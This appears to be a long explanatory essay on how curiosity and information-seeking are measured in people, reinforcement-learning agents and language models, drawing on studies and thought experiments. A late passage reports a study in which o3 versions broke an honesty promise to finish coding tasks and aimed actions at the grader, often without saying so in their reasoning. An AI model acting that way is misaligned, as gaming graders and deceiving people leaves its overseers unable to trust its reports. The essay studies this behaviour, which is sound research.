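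Liew and colleagues also note that in three earlier data sets, including the 2016 card lottery, people who took free information more often were less willing to pay for it. This is strange if each person puts a fixed value on knowing, because anyone who would pay 1 cent for information should also take it for free. They suggest that people may decide about free and costly information in different ways.

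Careless choices could also produce some of this pattern. Two people might both like free information but think it isn't worth a cent. The careful one takes it on every free trial and never pays. The other presses a key at random on one trial in five, taking free information 90 per cent of the time and paying 10 per cent of the time. The second person looks less curious when information is free and more curious when it has a price, though both value it equally. Bennett and colleagues found that the participants with the strongest apparent preference for information were also the least consistent. Their model separated preference from inconsistency and still needed a value for information, but a simple count of purchases mixes them.

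We cannot tell from choices alone why even a careful buyer pays for information. Bennett and colleagues show that their model predicts exactly the same choices if they replace its penalty for uncertainty with a bonus for information. They suggest that brain recordings might distinguish the two, since the brain processes pleasant and unpleasant things in different circuits. Someone who understands the rules of the card lottery and deliberately pays 3 cents gives up 1.5 cents on average, so they must value something other than the prize at least that much. They could value the knowledge itself, or they could value feeling calmer or more hopeful for 18 seconds, in which case the information is still a means to an end.

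## Tests of information-seeking in language models

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read instructions as people do, so an experimenter could give them the card lottery almost unchanged. The result would be harder to interpret because of how these models learn. Unlike a curiosity-only agent, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing, in which people often ask questions and describe what fascinates them. Its developers then train it on example answers, people's ratings and rewards for completing tasks, usually with no curiosity bonus.

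This later training teaches models to look for information, but mostly as a means to something else. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods. One of them, Search-R1, rewards a model for a correct final answer and leaves it to learn which searches help. CoBRA compares how well a model does with and without a search tool, to teach it when a search is worthwhile. StepSearch is closer to a curiosity bonus because it rewards individual searches for information gain, but it combines this with feedback on the answer.

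When a language model writes that it would love to know more, it could be imitating people, writing in a style its developers rewarded, or looking for something its task requires. It could also value the answer for its own sake, but the sentence alone is no reason to prefer that explanation.

### Curious questions in conversation

The easiest measure is how often a model asks questions that sound curious. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) collected the questions that assistants had asked users in four public conversation datasets and used another language model to classify them. "What problem does it solve?" counted as curiosity-oriented, while "Would you like me to continue?" did not. Between 17 and 28 per cent of the questions were curiosity-oriented, depending on the dataset. People who checked a sample agreed with the model about whether a question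 was curiosity-oriented 92 per cent of the time. In one of the datasets, people had written the assistant's replies, so its figure describes human writers playing an assistant.

Borah and colleagues use "model curiosity" to mean observable behaviour and do not attribute an inner state to the models. This caution is needed because their categories describe what a question does in a conversation. "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curious, but a tutor who already knows the answer might ask it to make a pupil think. Users tended to write longer and more exploratory messages after curiosity-oriented questions than after comparable ordinary ones. A developer who wants engaging conversations might therefore reward such questions, whether or not the model has any use for the reply.

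In an earlier study, *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) told models to assume they came from a particular country and to write questions on a given topic. They compared these with questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. The models asked more open-ended questions than people did, and their style varied less from country to country. They were also poor at ranking the topics that interested people in each country. Llama 3 8B did best, with a correlation of only 0.17 between its rankings and the human ones, and GPT-4o's was −0.29.

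The study measures how well these models imitate human curiosity, not whether they seek information themselves, because the task was to write questions that other people might ask. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on human questions from three countries narrowed the gap between its questions and people's by up to half.

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, came closer to measuring what a model would pursue. They gave 11 models short arguments on political and social topics and asked whether each argument provided information worth pursuing for a stated objective. The score was the probability that the model would answer "Yes". Each model made 10,082 judgements, and the models often disagreed. For example, one argument was that a multi-party system could make it harder to pass policies. When the objective concerned opposing collectivism,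 this argument's scores were 0.97 and 1.00 for two Llama models and about zero for all three Qwen models.

No decision depended on these judgements, but the model gave up nothing by answering "Yes". The question also named an objective, so a high score may mean only that the information seemed useful for that objective. The disagreement is still a reason not to generalise from one model's apparent interests to another's.

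### Agents without a task

In conversation, a user usually wants something, and the model may ask questions to help provide it. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave the models no task. He ran Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model ended each cycle by writing a note to itself that began the next one. The model could store memories and message a human operator, who replied briefly, but it could not act on anything else.

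Szeider found three patterns. In seven runs, the model set itself a project. One o3 run began by reviewing what it knew about ant colonies and ended with a new algorithm, in which simulated ants mark paths that others should avoid. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini, for instance, predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and revised the experiment. In the other seven runs, the model developed philosophical ideas about its nature. All GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects, all Opus runs were philosophical, and Grok produced one run of each kind.

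The prompt accounts for much of this. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that "must proactively choose what to explore". Developers train these models to follow instructions, so even a model with no curiosity would probably explore under this prompt. The model also had little opportunity to stop, because the system restarted it as soon as it finished a response. In the Gemini run, the operator reinforced the message by explaining that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it.

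The prompt did not specify a subject, however, and different models chose different ones. These differences must come largely from the models themselves, and Szeider thinks they probably reflect training data and design. Szeider used settings that make a model choose its most likely words nearly every time, so repeated runs from the same prompt should be similar. This makes the consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus less impressive. All 18 runs used the same prompt, which mentioned exploration, so they cannot show what the models would have done without that mention.

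Szeider's agents also had little to explore beyond their own writing and the operator's replies. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The models had no task and up to 100 steps to explore freely and gather as much useful information as possible. The researchers had listed the places, objects and facts that a good explorer should discover in each world, and measured how much of the list each model found.

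| Model | Average coverage | After training on task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2% | 12.6% |

Training on task reward made both Qwen models worse explorers. In the household, Qwen2.5 7B stopped after about 12 steps on average, compared with 37 before training. Ye and colleagues then alternated task training with training that rewarded coverage of the list. The resulting agents explored more efficiently and did better at tasks. When they could explore first, the Qwen2.5 agents completed 73 per cent of tasks, compared with 67 per cent for agents trained on task reward alone.

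Claude's high coverage may show only how well the model follows an instruction to explore. The Qwen results are more informative about where exploration comes from, because they show that it can fall or rise with the reward used in training. Ye and colleagues trained some agents only to explore, but the reward came from a list that the designers had drawn up rather than from what the agent found novel or surprising, so these were not curiosity-only agents in the usual sense.

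### Asking for facts that cannot change a plan

A test of curiosity needs facts that a model can ask for but that make no difference to its decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, included such facts in Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks. In one task, the model plans journeys for two vehicles using incomplete records. An operator knows the missing facts but reveals them only in answer to questions about specific things, so the model learns nothing by asking whether there is anything else to know. One missing fact is that Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Another is that Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds equally important but does not change the best plan.

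(The operator in the main experiment was another language model. Tang and colleagues designed it to answer as tersely as the 19 people who had played the part in an earlier study.)

To find out how much each fact matters, an optimisation program compares the problem with and without it. Let L be the fraction by which a plan falls short of the best possible one, with L = 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The value of the fact is then

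Δ = min over plans of max(L without the fact, L with the fact)

Suppose there are only two plans. Plan A loses nothing if the fact is false but loses 0.5 if it is true. Plan B loses 0.1 if the fact is false and nothing if it is true. The worst-case losses are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so B is the safer plan and Δ is 0.1. Unlike the V of the coin game, which averages over probabilities, Δ depends on the worst case. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, Δ is zero and learning the fact has no instrumental value on either measure.

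A fact can have a large effect on the outcome without being useful for the decision. In one task, the model chooses a blend of ingredients for sweets. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. The price of maltose does change it, and a model given every other fact could still lose 9.3 per cent without that price.

The table shows how often four models asked about each kind of fact before submitting their first plan.

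| Model | Asked about facts that change the plan | Asked about matched facts that do not | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39% | 27% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36% | 31% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36% | 29% | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2% | 0% | 0.6 |

The models asked for many useless facts and only slightly preferred useful ones. In 17 larger tasks, even this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked for 24 per cent of the useful facts and 21 per cent of the useless ones, while Gemini and DeepSeek asked for useless facts slightly more often than useful ones.

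The test did not penalize questions directly. The operator could send at most 15 messages, so a wasted question hurt the model only if it left too few messages for a useful one. Failing to ask the right questions did much more harm. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58 per cent of tasks, and its average loss was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start.

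Asking about a useless fact here is poor evidence of curiosity, because the model did not know the fact was useless and would have had to work out how the best plan depended on it to find out. It also did not know what the answer would be. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline made no difference to the best plan, but a 9:00 deadline might have, so the model could have had a practical reason to ask. Participants in the card lottery, by contrast, knew before paying that no answer could affect the prize.

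It is also hard to tell why the models stopped asking questions. On the easiest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked only 3.3 questions on average, well below the limit, and left some useful facts undiscovered. A model with a general tendency to seek information would have had reason to keep asking. But GPT-6.1 Sol's training may have discouraged it from asking people too many questions, which would hide any such tendency.

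### Preferred outcomes and better work

If models' stated preferences reliably guided their behaviour, experimenters could simply ask them whether they like finding things out. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this link for other preferences. They first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, or adopting different policies. Each model's choices were consistent enough to form a ranking, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices not used to build them.

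The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt told the model that its piece was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

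| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" as a description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

If offering a preferred outcome had no effect, the resulting text would win 50 per cent of the time. Across 8,400 pairs of texts, the win rate was close to that, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. No model did reliably better on any task when the prompt offered an outcome it preferred. The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Larger differences in preference did not help, and neither did letting the models reason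 before they wrote essays.

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a July 2026 post about the experiments, objected that models often suspect they are being tested, and that a model that thinks the sponsor is fictional has no reason to work harder for the pandas. The post's author replied that harmful outcomes had changed the models' work when presented in the same kind of prompt. He added that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion and much more often suggested that they believed the scenario. The first point is weaker than the second because developers train models not to assist with harm, and that training may affect their writing even when they think the scenario is invented.

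Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Motivation in Large Language Models* that models behave as if they have motivation. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the researchers told the models to choose one of two tasks and carry it out, but recorded only the choice. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the models' work (0.33 to 0.41).

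The post's author gave two reasons why the studies need not conflict. First, his own experiments kept the task the same and changed only the reward for doing it well, whereas Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks. Second, a model that calls itself motivated may be predicting that it will do the task well, which would explain why stated motivation correlates with quality. In the experiment where models chose a task, Nahum and colleagues stopped each model before it did any work on its choice.

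The two studies partly agree. When Nahum and colleagues promised a model $1,000 for one of the two tasks, it was much more likely to choose that task, but encouraging prompts of this kind did not consistently improve its work. Zhou and Ackerman cite a similar result from Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Stated preferences may therefore predict what a model chooses better than how hard it works. We cannot use Zhou and Ackerman's null result to predict the outcome of a test that offers information for sale, because such a test would measure a choice and because they did not measure any preference for information.

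Imitation is a more serious problem for the motivation ratings. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of other people and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. For instance, models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people expected of humans but not of AI systems. A language model can't volunteer at a shelter, so the rating probably reflects what people write about volunteering. A model's report that it would enjoy learning something could also reflect what people write.

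### Rooms with costs and rewards

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) attached costs and rewards to choices a model could make. Claude models moved between four virtual rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about subjects the model had said it would like to discuss. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. To find each model's favourite subjects, the researchers had asked it 300 times what it wanted to talk about, using three slightly different questions.

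Each session began with a tour, in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter. It could then move between rooms and read letters as it liked. In other conditions, the researchers introduced hypothetical costs and rewards to see whether the model would weigh them consistently against its preferences. They borrowed the idea from animal welfare research, which uses such trade-offs to test how strong an animal's preferences are.

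Tagliabue and Dung found that the models' stated preferences matched their behavior fairly well, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. They aimed to measure welfare and remain uncertain whether they succeeded. The match does not rule out imitation, because a model that had learned to write like someone who loves philosophy could also pick the philosophy room. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that their test assumes the choices reflect preferences and not, for instance, a tendency to please people.

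Even a model that gave something up to enter its favourite room might not be doing so to learn something. The tour has already shown it what the room contains, and the letters are messages for it to answer, so it may want to discuss a subject without wanting to learn about it.

Ask2Decide offers useless facts without requiring the model to give anything up for them, while Tagliabue and Dung attach costs to topics of conversation. In the card lottery, Bennett and colleagues asked people to give something up for an answer they knew could not affect any decision. None of these language-model studies makes a model that offer, so they leave open whether any model would accept it.

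## What a costly-information test can show about an agent's motives

Suppose an experimenter made that offer to an artificial agent and the agent accepted. We could infer little about its motives until we knew which other kinds of agent would also have accepted. We can work this out in some detail for artificial agents, because someone chose the training reward and could have chosen a different one. An invented example with round numbers is enough to show how.

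### Five agents and a curtain

An agent passes through a series of rooms and sometimes returns to an old one. It gets 10 points each time it leaves a room, whatever it did inside. In each room, a curtain hides a card that shows either a circle or a square, with equal odds. The card in a given room never changes and does not affect the points. The agent can give up some of its points to lift the curtain.

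A task planner has an accurate model of the rooms and maximises points, so it never pays for a look.

A mixed-reward agent trains on points plus a curiosity bonus worth 3 points for an unseen card. It lifts the curtain whenever doing so loses it fewer than 3 points. A curiosity-only agent trains on the bonus alone.

An agent that looks out of habit was trained in different rooms, where the card showed which of two doors led to the 10 points. Guessing won 5 points on average and looking guaranteed 10, so looking raised the agent's average score as long as the deduction for looking was below 5 points. The agent has had no training since then, and the cards it now encounters are no use to it.

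A hedging planner also maximises points, but it accounts for the chance that the card will matter later, like a player in the coin game who has not yet heard which game the organiser will run. It assigns a one-in-ten chance to a future task in which knowing the card would gain it 20 points, so a look is worth 2 points to it.

The table shows what to expect from each, assuming that the two agents with a bonus are still training on it.

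| Agent | Price in points rises | Guarantee that the card is irrelevant | New random card on every visit | Card the agent has already seen | Training continues, and looking never earns points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Mixed-reward agent | Stops at 3 | Still pays up to 3 | Stops if the bonus is for information gain, continues if it is for surprise | Stops | Continues while there are unseen cards |
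| Curiosity-only agent | Looks at any price | Still looks | Stops if the bonus is for information gain, continues if it is for surprise | Stops | Continues while there are unseen cards |
| Habitual looker | Stops near 5 if prices varied in training, otherwise hard to predict | Still looks | Still looks | Probably still looks | Gradually stops if looking costs points |
| Hedging planner | Stops at 2 | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops once a later use seems unlikely enough |

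Raising the price is of limited help in identifying the agent. Three of the five agents have a cut-off, and their cut-offs differ only because of the numbers in the example. A cut-off measures how much the agent values a look but doesn't show why the agent values it.

The guarantee of no later use identifies the hedging planner. A programmer can provide it by setting the chance of a later use to zero in the planner's model, but an agent that learns only from experience has to find out room by room. Suppose the hedging planner puts the chance at 1/(10 + n) after n rooms without a use. A look is then worth 20/(10 + n) points. If each look deducts 1.50 points, the agent stops looking after the fourth room, and if each deducts 0.50, it stops after the 30th.

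*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent close to the habitual looker. The agent earned reward for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. The surplus keys earned it nothing, and fetching them delayed its reward. Someone who saw only the test mazes might conclude that the agent valued keys for their own sake. The training reward covered only chests, so it doesn't support that conclusion, but it doesn't refute it either, because an agent trained to collect keys as a means of opening chests may have come to treat them as an end.

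### A price the agent's reward can register

The curiosity-only agent lifts the curtain whether it must give up 1 point or 1,000. Points play no part in its reward, so this willingness doesn't show an extraordinary devotion to knowledge. If the running total appears on the screen, giving up points might even be slightly rewarding, because the total changes in a way that the predictor may not foresee.

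A real price has to come out of something its reward tracks, such as time or access to other novelty. Suppose an unseen card gives a reward of 1 and a nearby unexplored corridor gives 0.3 per step. If lifting the curtain takes two steps, the agent gives up 0.6 to gain 1, so it looks. If lifting takes five steps, it gives up 1.5 and should take the corridor. (This ignores discounting, and the corridor's reward would fall as the agent explored it.)

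A costly-information test is worth running on a curiosity-only agent, but it measures something narrower than the card lottery did with people. People in the lottery gave up money, which they wanted for other reasons. An agent rewarded only for novelty has only other novelty to give up, so its choices show which observations earn more of that same reward, but not how much it values knowing compared with anything else.

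### Lookalikes

An agent may refuse information only because it would have to give up too much to get it, and some curiosity rewards lead an agent to pass up even free information. Viteri and colleagues built small worlds in which one opening action reveals an unknown bit about how the world works and the others reveal nothing about it. In one, the best policy for an agent rewarded for varied actions and varied next states takes the revealing action only a third of the time. In another, an agent rewarded for spreading its time evenly over states goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. Refusing free information is therefore weak evidence that an agent's training reward contained no form of curiosity.

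Among agents that spend points on information, the hardest to tell apart are the hedging planner and a mixed-reward agent with a bonus for information gain. If that bonus is lowered from 3 to 2, both spend up to 2 points on an unseen card and nothing on a random or familiar one. Only a guarantee that the cards will never be useful, if the planner believes it, will separate them cleanly. Further training may not, because the planner's interest fades as the cards keep proving useless, and the bonus agent's could fade over the same period if the cards follow a pattern it gradually learns. A new kind of card might then revive both agents' interest.

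An agent with a surprise bonus and an agent with a habit of looking will both keep paying for random cards, but showing them familiar cards will usually tell them apart. The table leaves out other possible explanations for paying. Beierholm and Dayan's lapsing learner would pay a small amount for early news even though it assigns no value to information, and a language model might pay because people in its training text would have done so.

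### When training stops

The table assumes that the bonus is still active. But a trained policy can usually run without its bonus, so the agent may keep lifting curtains after the engineer removes the bonus.

A frozen agent will not behave quite as it did before, though, because its policy no longer adjusts as cards become familiar. Unless it has a memory of its own, the policy treats a room on the hundredth visit exactly as it did when training stopped. If training stopped early, the agent may lift the same curtain forever; if it stopped late, the agent may ignore the curtains it trained with, and its behaviour in new rooms depends on how the policy generalises. Freezing can also preserve exploration that further training on the bonus would have reduced. The Mario agent covered much more of Level 3 with its policy unchanged than after further training on curiosity.

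So the curiosity-only agent's results in the table can come to match the habitual looker's. If the two training histories produced the same policy, no test of the frozen agents could tell them apart. An experimenter could restart training, each agent with its original kind of reward, in rooms where looking loses points and is no use. The habitual looker would then gradually stop looking, while the curiosity-only agent would continue. If training restarted with points as the only reward, both would stop. But these results would show what each reward reinforces, which the engineer already knew, and would leave open what the frozen policy had been pursuing.

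A planner that still uses its reward function is different, because freezing its learned parameters doesn't remove the calculation that leads it to favor an unseen card. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* draws a related distinction. It argues that artificial reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that plan ahead using a model of their environment are capable of something more like acting for reasons.

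### Does a frozen policy want to look?

Whether the frozen policy still expresses a desire depends partly on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies desires with dispositions to act. In the theory's simplest form, an agent desires something if it is disposed to act to bring it about. The frozen policy easily meets this definition, but the definition also covers behavioural tics, so a person who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

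The usual repair is to require that the agent be disposed to do whatever it believes will bring the thing about. An experimenter could test for this by disconnecting the cord that lifts the curtain and installing a lever that does the same job or a mirror that shows the card from behind. An agent that switches to the lever or the mirror has a disposition aimed at seeing the card, while one that keeps pulling the disconnected cord has something closer to a tic. The comparison is fair only if the agent has had a chance to discover how the new devices work, and a small network may have nothing that counts as a belief. Still, the repaired theory gives a usable answer, and that answer can be yes for a frozen agent.

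Some philosophers think that even a flexible disposition is not enough for desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) recounts Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, so it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on. A frozen policy that lifts every curtain by any available means looks a lot like Radioman.

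The philosopher Timothy Schroeder bases his account of desire on learning instead. On the theory he developed with Nomy Arpaly, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, meaning something that triggers reinforcement learning. As Pober explains, the desire is a lasting feature of how the reward system is organised. It can't be the momentary learning signal, since people have desires while they sleep. Schroeder uses the image of a light bulb wired to a switch, which must be connected but need not be on.

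While the curiosity-only agent trains, an unforeseen card triggers learning, so on this theory the agent plausibly has a desire. What it desires depends on the bonus. Under a prediction-error bonus, it would desire surprise, and calling this a desire for knowledge would overstate it.

Whether the agent keeps its desire when training stops depends on how the engineer stops it. If the engineer only pauses the learning algorithm and leaves the predictor connected, the agent keeps its desire, as a sleeping person does. If the engineer ships the policy alone, the desire is gone, because there is no longer a reward signal for the sight of a card to contribute to. Even then, the agent lifts the same curtains and gives up as much to do so.

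Many people will take that as an objection to the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the reverse oddity, that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. Schroeder defends the theory by arguing that desire is a natural kind, like gold, whose nature we have to discover. In humans, he argues, the dopamine system is the common cause of the actions and feelings we associate with desire, and its role is to drive learning. This defence is weaker for an artificial agent, which has no such common cause. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that the argument conflates two senses of "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or works towards, while in learning theory it is whatever strengthens behaviour. The objection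 seems especially apt for machines, because their "reward" is a number that a programmer has given that name.

Pober revises the theory so that a desire is the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding. In Pober's example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, eats some out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along, since her reward system was already set to respond to them. Under the revised theory, her desire could have begun after she tasted them. For artificial agents, the revision makes the critic relevant, a network that many reinforcement learners train alongside the policy to estimate future reward. An agent that kept its critic after training and consulted it before acting would be a stronger candidate for having a desire than an agent with only a policy.

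Another answer depends on how the agent was trained. Some philosophers hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, and a state can keep its function after the process that created that function has ended. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that gives rise to goals and that supervised learning, in which a system copies correct answers, is not. On a view like this, the frozen curiosity-only policy could keep a goal because of its training, while a network trained to copy all its actions would lack that goal even if the two behaved identically.

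These theories disagree about the frozen agent, but not about any fact the curtain test could reveal. They all accept that the agent gives up a certain amount to look and no longer learns from looking. Someone who reports that it "wants to know" is adding a theory of desire to the result.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Without using the word "desire", we can ask which reward an agent acts as if it were maximising. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning, and behaviour alone doesn't solve it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many reward functions can fit a single policy. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the starting point differ. A reward of zero everywhere also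 fits, since it makes all behaviour equally good, and no experiment can rule it out.

An agent's motives are importantly ambiguous when two substantially different rewards recommend the same actions in the observed environment. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on y, a square on some of the shortest routes. Moving the walls can separate the two explanations. In their example, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, which shows that it values y and roughly how much.

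Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can recover the reward to any desired accuracy, apart from the harmless ambiguity. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Their method uses repeated halving, which also works for the curtain. If an agent's cut-off lies between 0 and 8 points, three offers, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it to a range of 1 point.

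*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that choose partly at random. A single policy is compatible with many reward functions, one for each way of assigning long-run values to the states. An observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same agent with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

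These strong results support varying the offer, but they assume a fixed reward for each state, whereas a curiosity bonus changes with what the agent has already seen. Each look reduces the novelty that the experimenter is trying to measure, so every offer needs a fresh card, and the description of the agent's state has to include what it knows. Even with these changes, the test would still miss some bonuses. Potential-based bonuses don't change a perfect planner's choices, so an agent with such a bonus would refuse the curtain just as the task planner does.

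The theorems also assume that the agent is good at getting what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and show that the problem becomes much worse. They describe an agent as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, including any mistakes the agent makes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

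Several combinations of values and decision rules could explain why an agent gives up 2 points for a look. The agent may value knowing and choose well. It may value only points and choose badly, as the lapsing learner does. Or it may dislike knowing and systematically choose whatever it values least. The last combination is absurd, but it predicts the same choices as the first in every possible room, so testing more rooms won't help. Preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy in science, won't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reversed combination is about as simple as the sensible one, and that some degenerate combinations are simpler, such as an agent with no values that is built to act this way. To choose between them, an observer has to make assumptions about how the agent reasons that observation alone can't supply.

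How much this matters depends on the experimenter's question. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that it is often unnecessary to identify a reward uniquely, because all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome in a given application. An experimenter who only needs to predict whether the agent will give up 2 points for the next card can ignore the difference between valuing knowledge and miscalculating, but one who asks about the agent's motive can't. With an artificial agent, an engineer can often read the planning algorithm instead of guessing how competently the agent pursues its reward. This advantage largely disappears when the agent is a trained network whose planning is encoded in its weights.

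The ambiguity that an observer faces also affects training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training environment "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. They prove that when such environments are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can come within any given tolerance of the best score. If looking is useless in 1 per cent of the training rooms and loses the agent 1 point in each, an agent that always looks loses an average of only 0.01 points per room, and training may never correct it. A little variety can help, however. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, their agent was much more likely to go for the coin in later tests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead have an adversary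 search for the environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best score. An experimenter could similarly search for the rooms in which two candidate motives would lead to the most different behaviour.

### Changing beliefs and looking inside

To separate the hedging planner from an agent that values the card itself, a test could change what the agent believes about the card's future use, rather than the room, and leave everything else the same. Højmark and colleagues did something similar with language models. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims about what its grader rewards, then gave both copies the same tasks. In one task, the model could finish a coding job only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after fine-tuning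 on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent after fine-tuning on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

The same method could give two copies of an agent opposite beliefs about whether the cards will ever matter. If both kept paying the same amount, expected usefulness would be a poor explanation for the payments. Højmark and colleagues put the claims into training documents because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt or recognise it as a test. Simply telling an agent that a card is irrelevant has the same weakness.

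However, the interventions can have unintended effects. With the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Documents about useless cards might similarly change a model's interest in cards for reasons unrelated to what the documents say. And a model that pays under both beliefs might still be acting out of habit.

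Examining how the agent works internally could rule out more explanations. In a planner with readable code, researchers can check whether the score for lifting a curtain includes a term for later use, a separate bonus or both. In a network, they could look for an internal signal that tracks the card's expected usefulness and then suppress it. If the agent stopped looking, it was probably treating the card as a means. If it kept looking, it might be acting out of habit or because it values seeing the card for its own sake. Tests with familiar cards and a disconnected cord would help distinguish between these two explanations.

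This can work even when behaviour doesn't distinguish two agents. The lapsing learner and a monkey that values information might make identical choices, but their dopamine neurons should respond differently to an unexpectedly large drink. However, different parts of an agent can point to different goals. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign value to a location. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have missed the one guiding the agent's actions. The agent's goal is more plausibly found in the policy on a dispositional view and in the critic on Pober's view, so choosing where to look already involves choosing a theory.

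A language model's written reasoning is the easiest internal evidence to collect, but it is incomplete. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues add that such reasoning often does not closely match what the model then does. A model that paid for a useless card without mentioning curiosity could still be seeking information.

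### Exploring without a curiosity drive

A capable agent might not need curiosity. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to people who expect a superintelligent AI to be curious because it would otherwise fail to learn. They call this a false dilemma, because a mind that takes no delight in discovery can still estimate what a piece of information is likely to be worth and acquire it when that exceeds the cost.

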